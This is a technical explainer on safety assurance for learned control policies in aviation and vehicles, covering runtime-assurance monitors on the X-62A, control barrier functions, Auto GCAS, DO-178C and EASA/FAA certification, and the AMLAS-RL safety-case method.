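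### The limits around the agent

The X-62A has a system of "safety trips" that engineers first proved in the late 1990s. The system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots", but said no test was riskier than normal F-16 flying. The team also had rules for stopping a fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet.

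The safety pilot could disconnect the agent at any time. Kohler reports that no pilot had to do so during the dogfights, and the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said the same of the earlier flights. But with no takeovers in 21 flights, the takeover rate could still be as high as about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. That bound also assumes a single policy, and the software kept changing. The automatic trips could disconnect an agent without the pilot touching the switch, and neither Kohler nor Hefron says how often they did. The flights are therefore much better evidence for the combined system of trips and pilots than for any one agent.

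The tests were also narrow. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries. It describes two follow-on programmes. AIR is meant to study combat involving several aircraft and incomplete information, and VENOM is meant to feed agents sensor data from operational F-16s.

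The X-62A has continued to fly. The 310th Space Wing's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* describes a May 2024 flight in which Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat while agents responded to a simulated threat. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes tests of missile-evasion software and plans to add a radar to the jet. Test pilots still fly aboard so they can disconnect the agent if necessary.

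### The Simplex architecture

The usual design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which dates from 1998. Lui Sha, who applied it to aerospace in 2001, described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, divide it into the system under control, an untrusted primary controller, a trusted backup controller, a monitor and the logic that switches between the two controllers. The primary controller can be a learned policy or a human. At each check:

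1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state the system would be in at the next check if it took that action.
3. The monitor works out whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If it could, the policy's action goes through unchanged. Otherwise the backup controller takes over now.

The monitor allows the policy's action only if the backup could keep the system safe from the resulting state. If the backup can keep the system safe at the start, it therefore remains able to do so, however badly the policy behaves. The proof of this invariant doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so a network of any size can be the primary controller.

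Step 3 can use a safe set computed in advance. This set is hard to compute for complicated systems, so the monitor may instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state. The manoeuvre must stay within the limits and end in a state where the system can remain safe indefinitely, such as parked for a car or circling for an aircraft. Other designs use temporal-logic rules or a lookup table to decide which actions to allow.

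Designers must also decide when the policy gets control back. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the check passes again, but it may switch rapidly between the two controllers (chattering). A latched system waits for a separate condition, such as the end of the manoeuvre or a person's approval. The X-62A's trips are in effect latched, since they leave the safety pilot flying.

### When the brakes have to take over

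Suppose a vehicle is moving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the monitor acts every 0.5 seconds. The stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ m}.$$

If the policy keeps the speed constant, the vehicle covers another 10 m before the next check. The monitor must therefore switch to the brakes at a gap of 50 m. Waiting for another check would leave less than 40 m.

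If the policy might accelerate at 2 m/s² instead, the vehicle covers 10.25 m in the half second and reaches 21 m/s, from which it needs 44.1 m to stop. The threshold becomes

$$10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 \text{ m}.$$

A monitor that receives the proposed action can use whichever threshold applies. If it receives only the vehicle's position and speed, it must always use the worst-case threshold of 54.35 m.

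### Picking the nearest safe action

The switch in this example either leaves the policy alone or brakes as hard as it can. A filter changes the policy's action only as much as safety requires. It uses a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The control-barrier condition on an action $u$ is

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \geq -\alpha(h(x)),$$

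where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Well inside the safe region, $h$ may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so the system cannot leave. If some available action always satisfies the condition, $h$ is a control barrier function. The filter then takes the policy's proposal $u_{\text{des}}$ and finds the closest action that meets the condition:

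$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \geq 0.$$

For the vehicle, let $h = d - v^2/10$, the gap minus the stopping distance. Here $u$ is the acceleration, so $\dot{h} = -v - vu/5$. Choosing $\alpha(h) = h$ turns the condition into $u \leq 5h/v - 5$. At 20 m/s this gives:

| Gap (m) | $h$ (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
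|---|---|---|
| 68 | 28 | 2 |
| 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | −2.5 |
| 40 | 0 | −5 |

If the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² when the gap is 50 m, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. It starts to intervene at 68 m, earlier than the switch, but gently. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$ it would not intervene until 54 m. That is slightly too late for a filter that acts every half second, because by the filter's next action the vehicle could be 43.75 m from the obstacle and need 44.1 m to stop. The barrier condition guarantees safety only if the filter enforces it continuously, so a filter that acts at intervals needs an extra margin.

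Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a system based on this theory on the X-62A in September 2024. They believe it was the first such flight on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The primary controller was a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. Finding the nearest safe action requires derivatives that are expensive to compute for an aircraft, so their system, Guardrails, blends two commands instead:

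$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}.$$

The safety monitor repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and measures how close that turn would come to a limit. The weight $\lambda$ is near 0 when the turn would stay far from the limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region.

Guardrails kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of a forbidden area, even while the pilot pushed against the boundary. The measured load still exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The system had capped the commands correctly, but its model of how the aircraft responds to them was too simple. The system also began to intervene well before the jet reached the altitude floor, and the jet bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. Stronger intervention would reduce the bobbing, but the researchers wanted the pilot to keep some control.

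### Ground-collision avoidance and ASTM F3269

F-16s have carried a runtime-assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. It predicts whether a recovery manoeuvre would still clear the terrain. Just before it would be too late to recover, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

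Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. A 1995 study tested what pilots would accept by having them dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they stopped feeling comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

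Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and its primary controller is a person. The standard ASTM F3269 extends the approach to software that engineers cannot certify in the usual way. ASTM, a standards organisation, first published it in 2017, mainly for drones, and revised it in 2021. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain its main requirements in their paper *ASTM F3269*. The monitor, switch and backup must meet the assurance level that the uncertified function would otherwise have needed, and they may use only data that the system has checked. In every condition where the function will operate, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a backup must be able to keep the system safe. If either is missing for some condition, developers must add it or rule out flying in that condition.

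ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) includes a machine-learning autopilot among its worked examples. It is also meant to let developers upgrade the uncertified function with few changes to the approval. But authorities do not have to approve a system that meets the standard. In April 2024, the Test Pilot School's commandant said there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024).

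### Is it enough to certify the monitor and the backup?

Hobbs and colleagues argue that safety is no harder to verify for a more complex policy, and that changing the policy doesn't require verifying safety again. The invariance proof supports both claims, provided its assumptions hold in the real system.

One assumption behind the monitor is that its sensor data are accurate. If the sensor reads 50 m when the real gap is 45 m, the monitor may let the vehicle continue at 20 m/s for another half second. That leaves 35 m for braking, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. F3269 addresses this by requiring data to be checked before the monitor uses them. Auto GCAS also does not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, which makes sense when a pilot is flying. With a learned policy and nobody aboard, switching off the monitor would leave the policy unsupervised, so the system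 would need another backup.

The dynamics model matters just as much. On a wet road where the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², switching with 40 m left leads to a crash at about 9 m/s. Defenders reply that engineers can design for a range of conditions. If they design the monitor for braking of 4 m/s², acceleration of 2 m/s² and a sensor error of 5 m, its threshold rises to about 70 m.

That makes the vehicle safer but less useful. At this speed, a driver two seconds behind another car is 40 m away, so a monitor that treated the car ahead as stationary would brake constantly in normal traffic. It could allow for the other car's movement, but it would then depend on assumptions about how hard that car can brake. Auto GCAS shows that designers can make false alarms rare enough for pilots to accept. But pilots rarely fly close to the point where it activates, while a policy trained to maximise reward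 may operate near its monitor's limit whenever doing so earns more reward.

The backup also has to work from every state in which the monitor might activate it. Braking, for example, doesn't help a car if a lorry is close behind. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary at the same time, a system with a separate monitor for each danger may avoid the ground by crossing the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues note that an integrated system could find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but would take far more resources.

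The last backup on the X-62A is a safety pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a proposed test in which a neural network would fly the aircraft into formation behind a crewed jet. Besides the pilot, the plan included a barrier filter and the aircraft's own safety trips, and it allowed flights only in daylight and clear weather, away from other traffic. An operational drone would have to do without the pilot and probably many of those restrictions.

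Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, here the learned policy, not replace it. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) argues on practical grounds that runtime assurance is the most likely near-term route to certification until engineers can prove more about neural networks directly. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use much larger models.

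The claim that retraining requires no new verification also depends on where the monitor's numbers come from. If 2 m/s² is the most the vehicle can accelerate, the 54 m threshold remains valid for any new policy. If it is only the most the old policy ever commanded, a retrained policy could exceed it, and the monitor would switch too late. A retrained policy may also trigger the backup more often, and even with a valid threshold, each extra takeover depends on the sensors, the model and the brakes all working.

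## European aviation rules: what a regulator asks of a learned policy

An airliner or a commercial drone, unlike a military research jet such as the X-62A, needs approval from a civil authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both accept DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, as the usual way to show that software is fit to fly. DO-178C assumes that people write software from requirements. Since 2020 EASA has been working out what to ask for when training produces the software instead.

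### How airborne software gets approved

Engineers first work out what could happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The worst effect determines the software's design assurance level, from A to E. Level E software has no effect on safety, so the standard has no further requirements for it. For the other levels, the required work increases with the severity of the failure. For example, the requirements become stricter for structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised.

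| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and each condition's separate effect |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | None |

Suppose the software must warn the crew when the aircraft is below 500 feet, slower than 150 knots and has its landing gear up. Developers refine this into detailed requirements, precise enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. They record which lines of code implement each requirement and which requirement each line serves. They have to remove or explain any line that serves no requirement, because it may do something nobody intended.

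Testers then derive test cases from the requirements. They might try 499 and 501 feet, along with faulty inputs such as a negative speed. Afterwards they measure which parts of the code ran. Code that never ran is a sign that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there.

At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition affects the result by itself. The warning has three conditions and so eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough. In one test, all three conditions hold and the warning sounds. In each of the other three, only one condition fails, a different one each time, and the warning does not sound.

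These tests cannot measure how often the software will fail. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which means fewer than one per billion flight hours. By the $3/r$ rule from the taxi calculation, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Authorities accept evidence of a disciplined development process instead. That is reasonable partly because people can read the resulting code and follow its logic.

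### Why these steps lose their meaning for trained weights

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain how machine learning undermines this process. The ACAS Xu networks are a convenient example because they have only about 13,000 weights each.

For ACAS Xu, engineers had a lookup table that gave the right score for every advisory, but most learned functions have nothing similar. For example, nobody can write detailed requirements for recognising a runway from camera pixels, so labelled training images serve as the requirements, and a wrong label is in effect a wrong requirement.

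**Traceability.** One requirement for the ACAS Xu networks is that they never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is dead ahead. No particular group of weights implements this requirement. An engineer could trace it to all 13,000 weights, but every other requirement would trace to the same weights, so the trace could no longer be used to find missing or unwanted functions.

In the landing-gear code, a test at 300 feet also shows what happens at 290 feet, because the code follows the same path at both altitudes. In a network, some hidden units may switch on or off between two nearby inputs, so a correct answer at one input is weaker evidence about its neighbours unless a network verifier has checked the whole region.

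**Structural coverage.** The program that runs a network is a short loop that multiplies and adds numbers, then replaces negative results with zero. A single input runs every line. It usually switches some units on and leaves others off, which exercises both outcomes of the only important decision, whether a number is negative. Bezzecchi and his colleagues note that one test case can achieve 100% coverage. Testers could try to test every pattern of on and off units instead, but even a small network has far too many.

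Engineers can still judge how bad a learned policy's failure would be, since that depends on what the aircraft does with the output. But much of the extra work at assurance Levels A and B goes into structural coverage, and that work adds little confidence if one test already gives full coverage.

DO-178C still applies to the ordinary software that runs the network. But a developer could meet every objective for that software and learn almost nothing about whether the network's weights are right.

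### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA asks for learning assurance, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process. The developer has to show that the trained model meets its requirements, is robust to disturbances and performs well on inputs outside its training data. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a guide to the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft, compares this to judging students by what they studied and how they do on new exam problems, without looking inside their brains.

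Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. For a camera system that finds the runway during landing, similar to one of the use cases in EASA's guidance, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer sets requirements for the system and defines its ODD, such as the runway types, weather, light and distances it must handle.
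2. The developer collects images that cover the ODD, checks their labels and quality, and separates them into training, validation and test sets.
3. The developer trains the model and keeps enough records to link each version to its data and settings.
4. Engineers test the trained model on independent data, check that small changes in the input do not upset it, and estimate how well it will do on unseen images.
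5. Programmers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, and engineers show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. Engineers install the model in the full system and verify that system against its original requirements.

Step 5 is needed because training usually happens on powerful computers, while avionics have limited memory and may use less precise arithmetic. An approval doesn't automatically carry over to different hardware, so the developer has to analyse what the change affects and repeat the relevant checks.

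The ODD partly makes up for the lost traceability. Engineers can't trace an output to a line of code, but they can show that the system was operating within its declared conditions and that the test data covered those conditions. A policy's ODD boundaries need to be set with great care. The HorizontalCAS proof covered one fixed pair of aircraft speeds, and the original ACAS Xu networks failed at other speeds within their operating range.

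#### Bounds on unseen data

In Objective LM-04, EASA calls for a quantifiable bound on how well a model performs on data it has not seen. The simplest such bound uses the $3/r$ rule in reverse, dividing 3 by the number of error-free tests. If a model makes no errors on 10,000 test images, and these are independent samples from the conditions of use, its error rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence.

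Suppose the 10,000 images come from only 100 landings. Images from the same landing have the same runway, weather and light, so the model may get all of them wrong. If so, the test is closer to 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3% per landing. If a learned policy also steers the aircraft, its errors can compound and lead it to views that would not occur in landings flown by people.

#### Explanations and monitoring

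EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability gives pilots or controllers the information they need to use an output, at the right time and level of detail. Development explainability gives engineers, certifiers and accident investigators a deeper technical account. If engineers can't fully explain a model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures.

Developers must also record data from the system in service so they can monitor its safety. In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect worsening performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour. The agency also warns that a human "in the loop" is not enough alone. The person needs a realistic role, training and a workable way to take over. For example, Waymo's remote assistant was in the loop but wrongly answered that no school bus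 was present.

### From assistance to advanced automation

EASA sorts AI applications into four levels according to how much authority the system has.

| Level | What the system does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to decisions | Sorting sensor data |
| 1 | Helps a person who makes every decision | Suggesting a cruising altitude |
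| 2 | Makes some decisions itself, while a person supervises and can override it | The X-62A's agents with a safety pilot |
| 3 | Acts with full authority, with a remote person who responds to alerts or with nobody involved | A drone that avoids other aircraft by itself |

These levels describe how much authority a system has, while the design assurance levels describe the consequences of failure. A Level 1 system could still be dangerous if it gave pilots convincing but wrong advice during an emergency. EASA therefore adjusts its demands to both.

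The latest draft also introduces a "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally counted the harm a system could cause by failing, without crediting the accidents it might prevent. Under the draft, a system that is shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. The idea needs limits because a safety system can also create danger, as ACAS Xu did when it caused a near collision in the tail chase.

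The draft also allows developers to gather experience in "shadow operations", where a system runs on real data without controlling anything. This works well for a system that labels images, but for a policy it is only a step-wise test, like the count of dangerous sepsis doses.

### Three European documents

EASA published Issue 02 of its AI Concept Paper on 6 March 2024. It covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 and shows applicants what the agency will probably expect, but it is not binding. It focuses on offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it enters service and then stays fixed. EASA also decided not to accept machine learning, at first, in items at design assurance levels A or B.

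EASA then published the first proposed rules on 10 November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act, which obliges the agency to bring the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules. The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, and only supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and hybrid AI later, according to Unmanned Airspace.

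The proposal also excludes some systems. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website for drone operators, lists systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in service, and hybrid AI with a high impact on safety. By that account, the proposed rules would not cover a policy trained with RL, even if its weights never changed again, or a network that controlled an airliner, however it was trained.

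EASA released the third document, Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says it extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, including operations with no human user present. It is still guidance, so it does not change the scope of the NPA.

The rules are still far from final. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments on the NPA had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA had also not yet issued a second NPA, planned for 2026, which is meant to adapt the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA lists existing regulations on aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes among those the second NPA would affect.

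### What reinforcement learning and symbols change

Guidance on reinforcement learning has to deal with systems like the experimental air traffic control agent in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*. The agent is a neural network that receives the positions of aircraft in a sector, their deviation from their planned routes and the time since its last action. It learns in a simulator from a reward that reflects several goals, including safe separation and short routes. The policy is then fixed before a trial with live traffic data.

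This agent has no labelled data set to inspect. Its training examples come from the simulator and depend on its own earlier actions, so checking that the data represent real traffic means checking the simulator. Checking the reward replaces checking labels. If the reward gives too much weight to short routes, for example, the policy may learn to accept smaller gaps between aircraft. A test set of separate traffic situations checks only one decision at a time.

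In Proposed Issue 03, EASA extends learning assurance from training data to training scenarios and knowledge bases. The developer has to show that this material is correct, complete and representative. For RL, the scenarios would have to include the rare situations where a policy is most likely to fail.

The draft gives symbolic systems, which EASA calls logic- and knowledge-based systems, their own form of assurance. EASA separates them from ordinary rule-based software, in which a programmer writes every rule into the code and the usual tracing and testing work. In a knowledge-based system, a reasoning engine draws conclusions from a store of facts and rules, and developers may not have foreseen every conclusion. They therefore need evidence about the knowledge base as well as the engine.

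Hybrid AI combines machine learning with a knowledge-based system. Waller gives neurosymbolic reasoning and large language models as examples in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, so the category contains very different designs. How a neurosymbolic system is classified would probably depend on how its symbolic part works. The few lines of code that stop the corridor robot are ordinary software, and DO-178C's methods suit them well. A reasoning engine that interprets traffic rules would need the new kind of assurance. The classification could matter commercially, because 120magl's summary of the NPA lists high-impact hybrid AI among the exclusions. In Issue 02, EASA had observed that aviation's strict safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based methods.

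### Standards first or applications first

EASA is writing general guidance before it approves many applications. The FAA began later, around 2022, and prefers to learn from individual projects. Under its 2024 roadmap, applicants use existing rules wherever they can. When those rules don't cover some part of a project, the FAA and the applicant agree on a way to show compliance for that case and record it in an issue paper.

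Collins Aerospace took this route with a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It submitted the network's design, ODD, training data, training process and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence could meet the agency's requirements. Cofer, who works for Collins, and his co-authors present the project as proof that machine learning can be certified under existing processes.

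However, this was a favourable case because the function is at Level D and a pilot decides whether to follow each recommendation. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers should be able to calculate the right answer for any test input, which they could not do for most RL policies.

The argument for Europe's approach is that manufacturers know early what they will have to show, and every applicant faces the same expectations. But the guidance may call for evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce. For example, EASA asks for generalization bounds, and the MLEAP research project has been looking for practical ways to obtain them. The FAA tests each demand on a real product at low risk, but an agreement about one altitude adviser may not help the next applicant much. Because the FAA waits for applications, developers of more ambitious systems also have little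 to plan around.

The EASA and FAA approaches partly overlap. EASA can also approve early applications case by case through special conditions, and the FAA supports industry standards. Both want to begin with trained models that stay fixed in service, which the FAA calls "learned" to distinguish them from "learning" systems that keep changing.

The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are developing a joint standard, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324, that could combine the two approaches. It uses the W-shaped process and keeps DO-178C for the final software. Its committee scheduled the first release for mid-2026 and limited it to Levels C and D because members could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late to support the new European rules.

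The FAA objected that the draft standard focused too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It wants evidence about six characteristics: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its ODD, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover its inputs. This evidence would guard against a bad network produced by a careful process. But the six characteristics mostly concern the output for a given input, so the ACAS Xu networks could do well on all of them and still turn the drone back into the intruder's path.

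If the two authorities ask for different evidence, manufacturers may have to certify the same system twice. Bezzecchi and his colleagues, who all work for manufacturers, warn that the cost could keep useful systems out of aircraft. They recommend joint pilot projects and more detailed published guidance. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the agencies' leaders will regularly review their work on certification and flight-deck automation.

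### The evidence a standard for policies would need

Proposed Issue 03, a non-binding draft, is the first EASA concept paper to extend the guidance to RL. No aviation rule in force specifies what a developer must show for a policy trained with RL. The failures in collision avoidance, driverless taxis and sepsis treatment suggest what such a rule would have to cover.

| Evidence needed | Closest existing requirement | What a policy adds |
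|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | ODD | Limits on how other aircraft, weather and sensors may change during an encounter |
| A realistic simulator | Data quality and representativeness | A required match with real dynamics, reactions and rare events |
| A suitable reward | Checks on requirements and labels | A search for unsafe behaviour that earns a high reward |
| Safety over time | Robustness and generalization bounds | A proof or a failure probability for whole encounters |
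| Enough testing | Structural coverage | A measure of which sequences of events the tests have covered |
| Recovery from errors | Tests of abnormal conditions | Tests that start where the policy's own mistakes lead |
| A safe override | ASTM F3269 | Evidence that the monitor and backup work in every state the policy can reach |
| Control of changes | Impact analysis | Agreement on which proofs and tests remain valid after retraining |

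The override is the best-developed item, thanks to ASTM F3269. For the simulator, developers can use methods from road-vehicle testing, but an aviation authority would still have to decide how close a match to require. Researchers have adapted an existing method for machine-learning safety arguments to RL, which helps organise the evidence but doesn't set the thresholds that evidence must meet.

Test coverage for sequences is much less mature. Testers can count the weather conditions or starting positions they have tried, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Certifiers have no accepted criterion for when to stop testing sequences, comparable to requiring that every statement in a program has run.

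A proof over whole encounters avoids that problem if its model of the aircraft is right, but the standard would have to specify how long an encounter the proof must cover. A limit based on what current tools can handle might be too short, because all four ACAS Xu failures took more steps than any problem in the 2025 verification competition.

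## AMLAS-RL: building a safety argument for reinforcement learning

A developer who had all the evidence a standard for policies might require would still have to explain why it shows that the system is acceptably safe. A safety case provides this explanation. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) proposes AMLAS-RL, a method for building a safety case for a policy trained with RL. It adapts AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, for example a network that recognises road signs.

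### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a broad claim and splits it into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. For the corridor robot, "the robot does not hit people" might split into "the lidar detects every person" and "the policy avoids everyone the lidar detects". Engineers often draw this as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate boxes for claims, evidence, context and assumptions. If one box contains the assumption that nothing in the corridor is lower than the lidar beam, an assessor who had seen the footstools could object to it.

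AMLAS has six stages. Each has an argument pattern, which is a ready-made piece of the diagram with blanks for the details of a particular system. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. Patterns are meant to reduce this risk by marking what developers must fill in.

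### Stages 1 and 2: the safety requirements

Imrie and colleagues use the example of a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. It must reach a goal in an area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could damage its cargo. It receives range readings in 16 directions for each of the goal, the zones and the obstacle, 48 in total. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

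Stage 1 sets the top claim, that the policy meets the safety requirements the wider system places on it. The evidence is a description of the vehicle and its surroundings, plus a hazard study. This stage is the same for RL as for supervised learning. The example has three requirements:

1. The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions.
2. It spends no more than 20 time steps of a mission in unsafe zones.
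3. It hits the obstacle on at most 10% of missions.

All three numbers rest on judgment. The 60% comes from "domain knowledge" and the 20 steps from the hazard study. Collisions matter because people have to retrieve a damaged vehicle, but Imrie and colleagues do not explain why one in ten is acceptable. At this point, AMLAS assumes the requirements are right and leaves their justification to the safety case for the whole system.

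The claim in Stage 2 is that the requirements for the learned component capture what the system needs. With supervised learning, engineers have to translate system requirements into requirements on the network, so "stop at stop signs" becomes a limit on how often the network may miss a sign. Little translation is needed for a policy that controls the whole vehicle, because the system requirements already describe its behaviour over a sequence of steps. The three requirements carry over unchanged, but the team flags the second and third as conflicting with reaching the goal, so that the engineers know to build them into the reward.

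### Stage 3: a simulator in place of a data set

For supervised learning, Stage 3 requires evidence that the data are relevant, accurate, complete and balanced. An RL policy generates its own data, so Imrie and colleagues apply these four properties to the simulator and the training procedure. Simulated sensors must resemble the real ones, the physics must be accurate, the scenarios must cover the operating environment, and the policy must revisit situations often enough during training to learn from them.

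This stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of data sets. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it, so they can't tune the policy to pass it. In the example, each training episode starts with every object placed at random and ends when the agent reaches the goal, a collision occurs or 500 steps have passed.

Imrie and colleagues state that their simulator can capture the vehicle and its environment "perfectly", which is easy when the vehicle exists only in simulation. For a real vehicle, this would be one of the hardest claims in the safety argument to support, and the example doesn't test it.

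### Stage 4: reward and training

Stage 4 covers choosing and training the model. Its claim is that the trained policy meets the requirements in the developers' own tests. The evidence is the test results and a log of design decisions. For RL the log must include the reward function, which here adds points when the vehicle gets closer to the goal and deducts 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. These penalties are also a matter of judgment. They discourage long stays in unsafe zones but don't enforce the 20-step limit, just as the AI Clinician's penalty discourages unsafe doses but doesn't rule them out.

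The developers ran 1,000 trials, judged that the policy met all three requirements and passed it to the verification team.

### Stage 5: checking the policy

The claim in Stage 5 is that the policy also meets its requirements in tests the developers did not design. The verification team ran 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also ran 5,000 trials to estimate the probabilities for a simplified model of the vehicle's journey, and then used the program PRISM to calculate how often that model meets the requirements.

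| Requirement | Developers' tests | Random starts | Simplified model | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal: at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 60.4% | 57.6% |
| Steps in unsafe zones: at most 20 | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 17.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle: at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% |

The vehicle did worse when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues concluded that it could not satisfy the first two requirements in that situation and that the team should go back to Stage 3.

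The passes are weaker evidence than they appear, because with 1,000 trials the 95% margin of error on the success rate is about 3 percentage points. A result of 60.2% therefore doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60%. If the true rate were 60.4%, it would take about 40,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that it exceeds 60%, which is feasible in a simulator. The 57.6% is also within the margin of error of 60%, so the evidence that the policy fails the first requirement is no better than the evidence that it passes. Someone also has to judge whether a requirement about missions in general should hold for the hardest starting positions.

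The second requirement limits the steps each mission can spend in unsafe zones, but the team compared that limit with an average across missions. If one mission in ten spends 70 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spend 10, the average is 16 even though a tenth of missions break the limit. The collision result is the most convincing, since 5.4% of 500 trials is well below 10%.

The developers' figures also show a problem that none of the requirements addresses directly. If 60.2% of trials ended at the goal and 7.6% in a collision, the other 32% ran out of energy. Successful missions had an average of 161 units of energy left, so many of the vehicles that ran out probably got stuck rather than moving slightly too slowly.

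PRISM's calculation is exact for the simplified model, but the model tracks only the stage of the journey, the remaining energy, and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. It leaves out the direction the vehicle is facing and its distance from the goal. The model's probabilities also come from trials of the same policy in the same simulator as the other tests, so its agreement with them adds little independent support.

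### Stage 6: deployment

Stage 6 would have to show that the requirements still hold once the policy is part of the full delivery system. The evidence is a set of integration tests and a log of errors. For RL, the log has to record sequences of states, because the cause of a crash may occur many steps before it.

The example vehicle never reached this stage. Imrie and colleagues say they would look for problems such as a policy that has learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which could earn a high reward but damage the cargo. If the log showed repeated crashes, the team might add a shield that replaces the policy's action with a known safe one.

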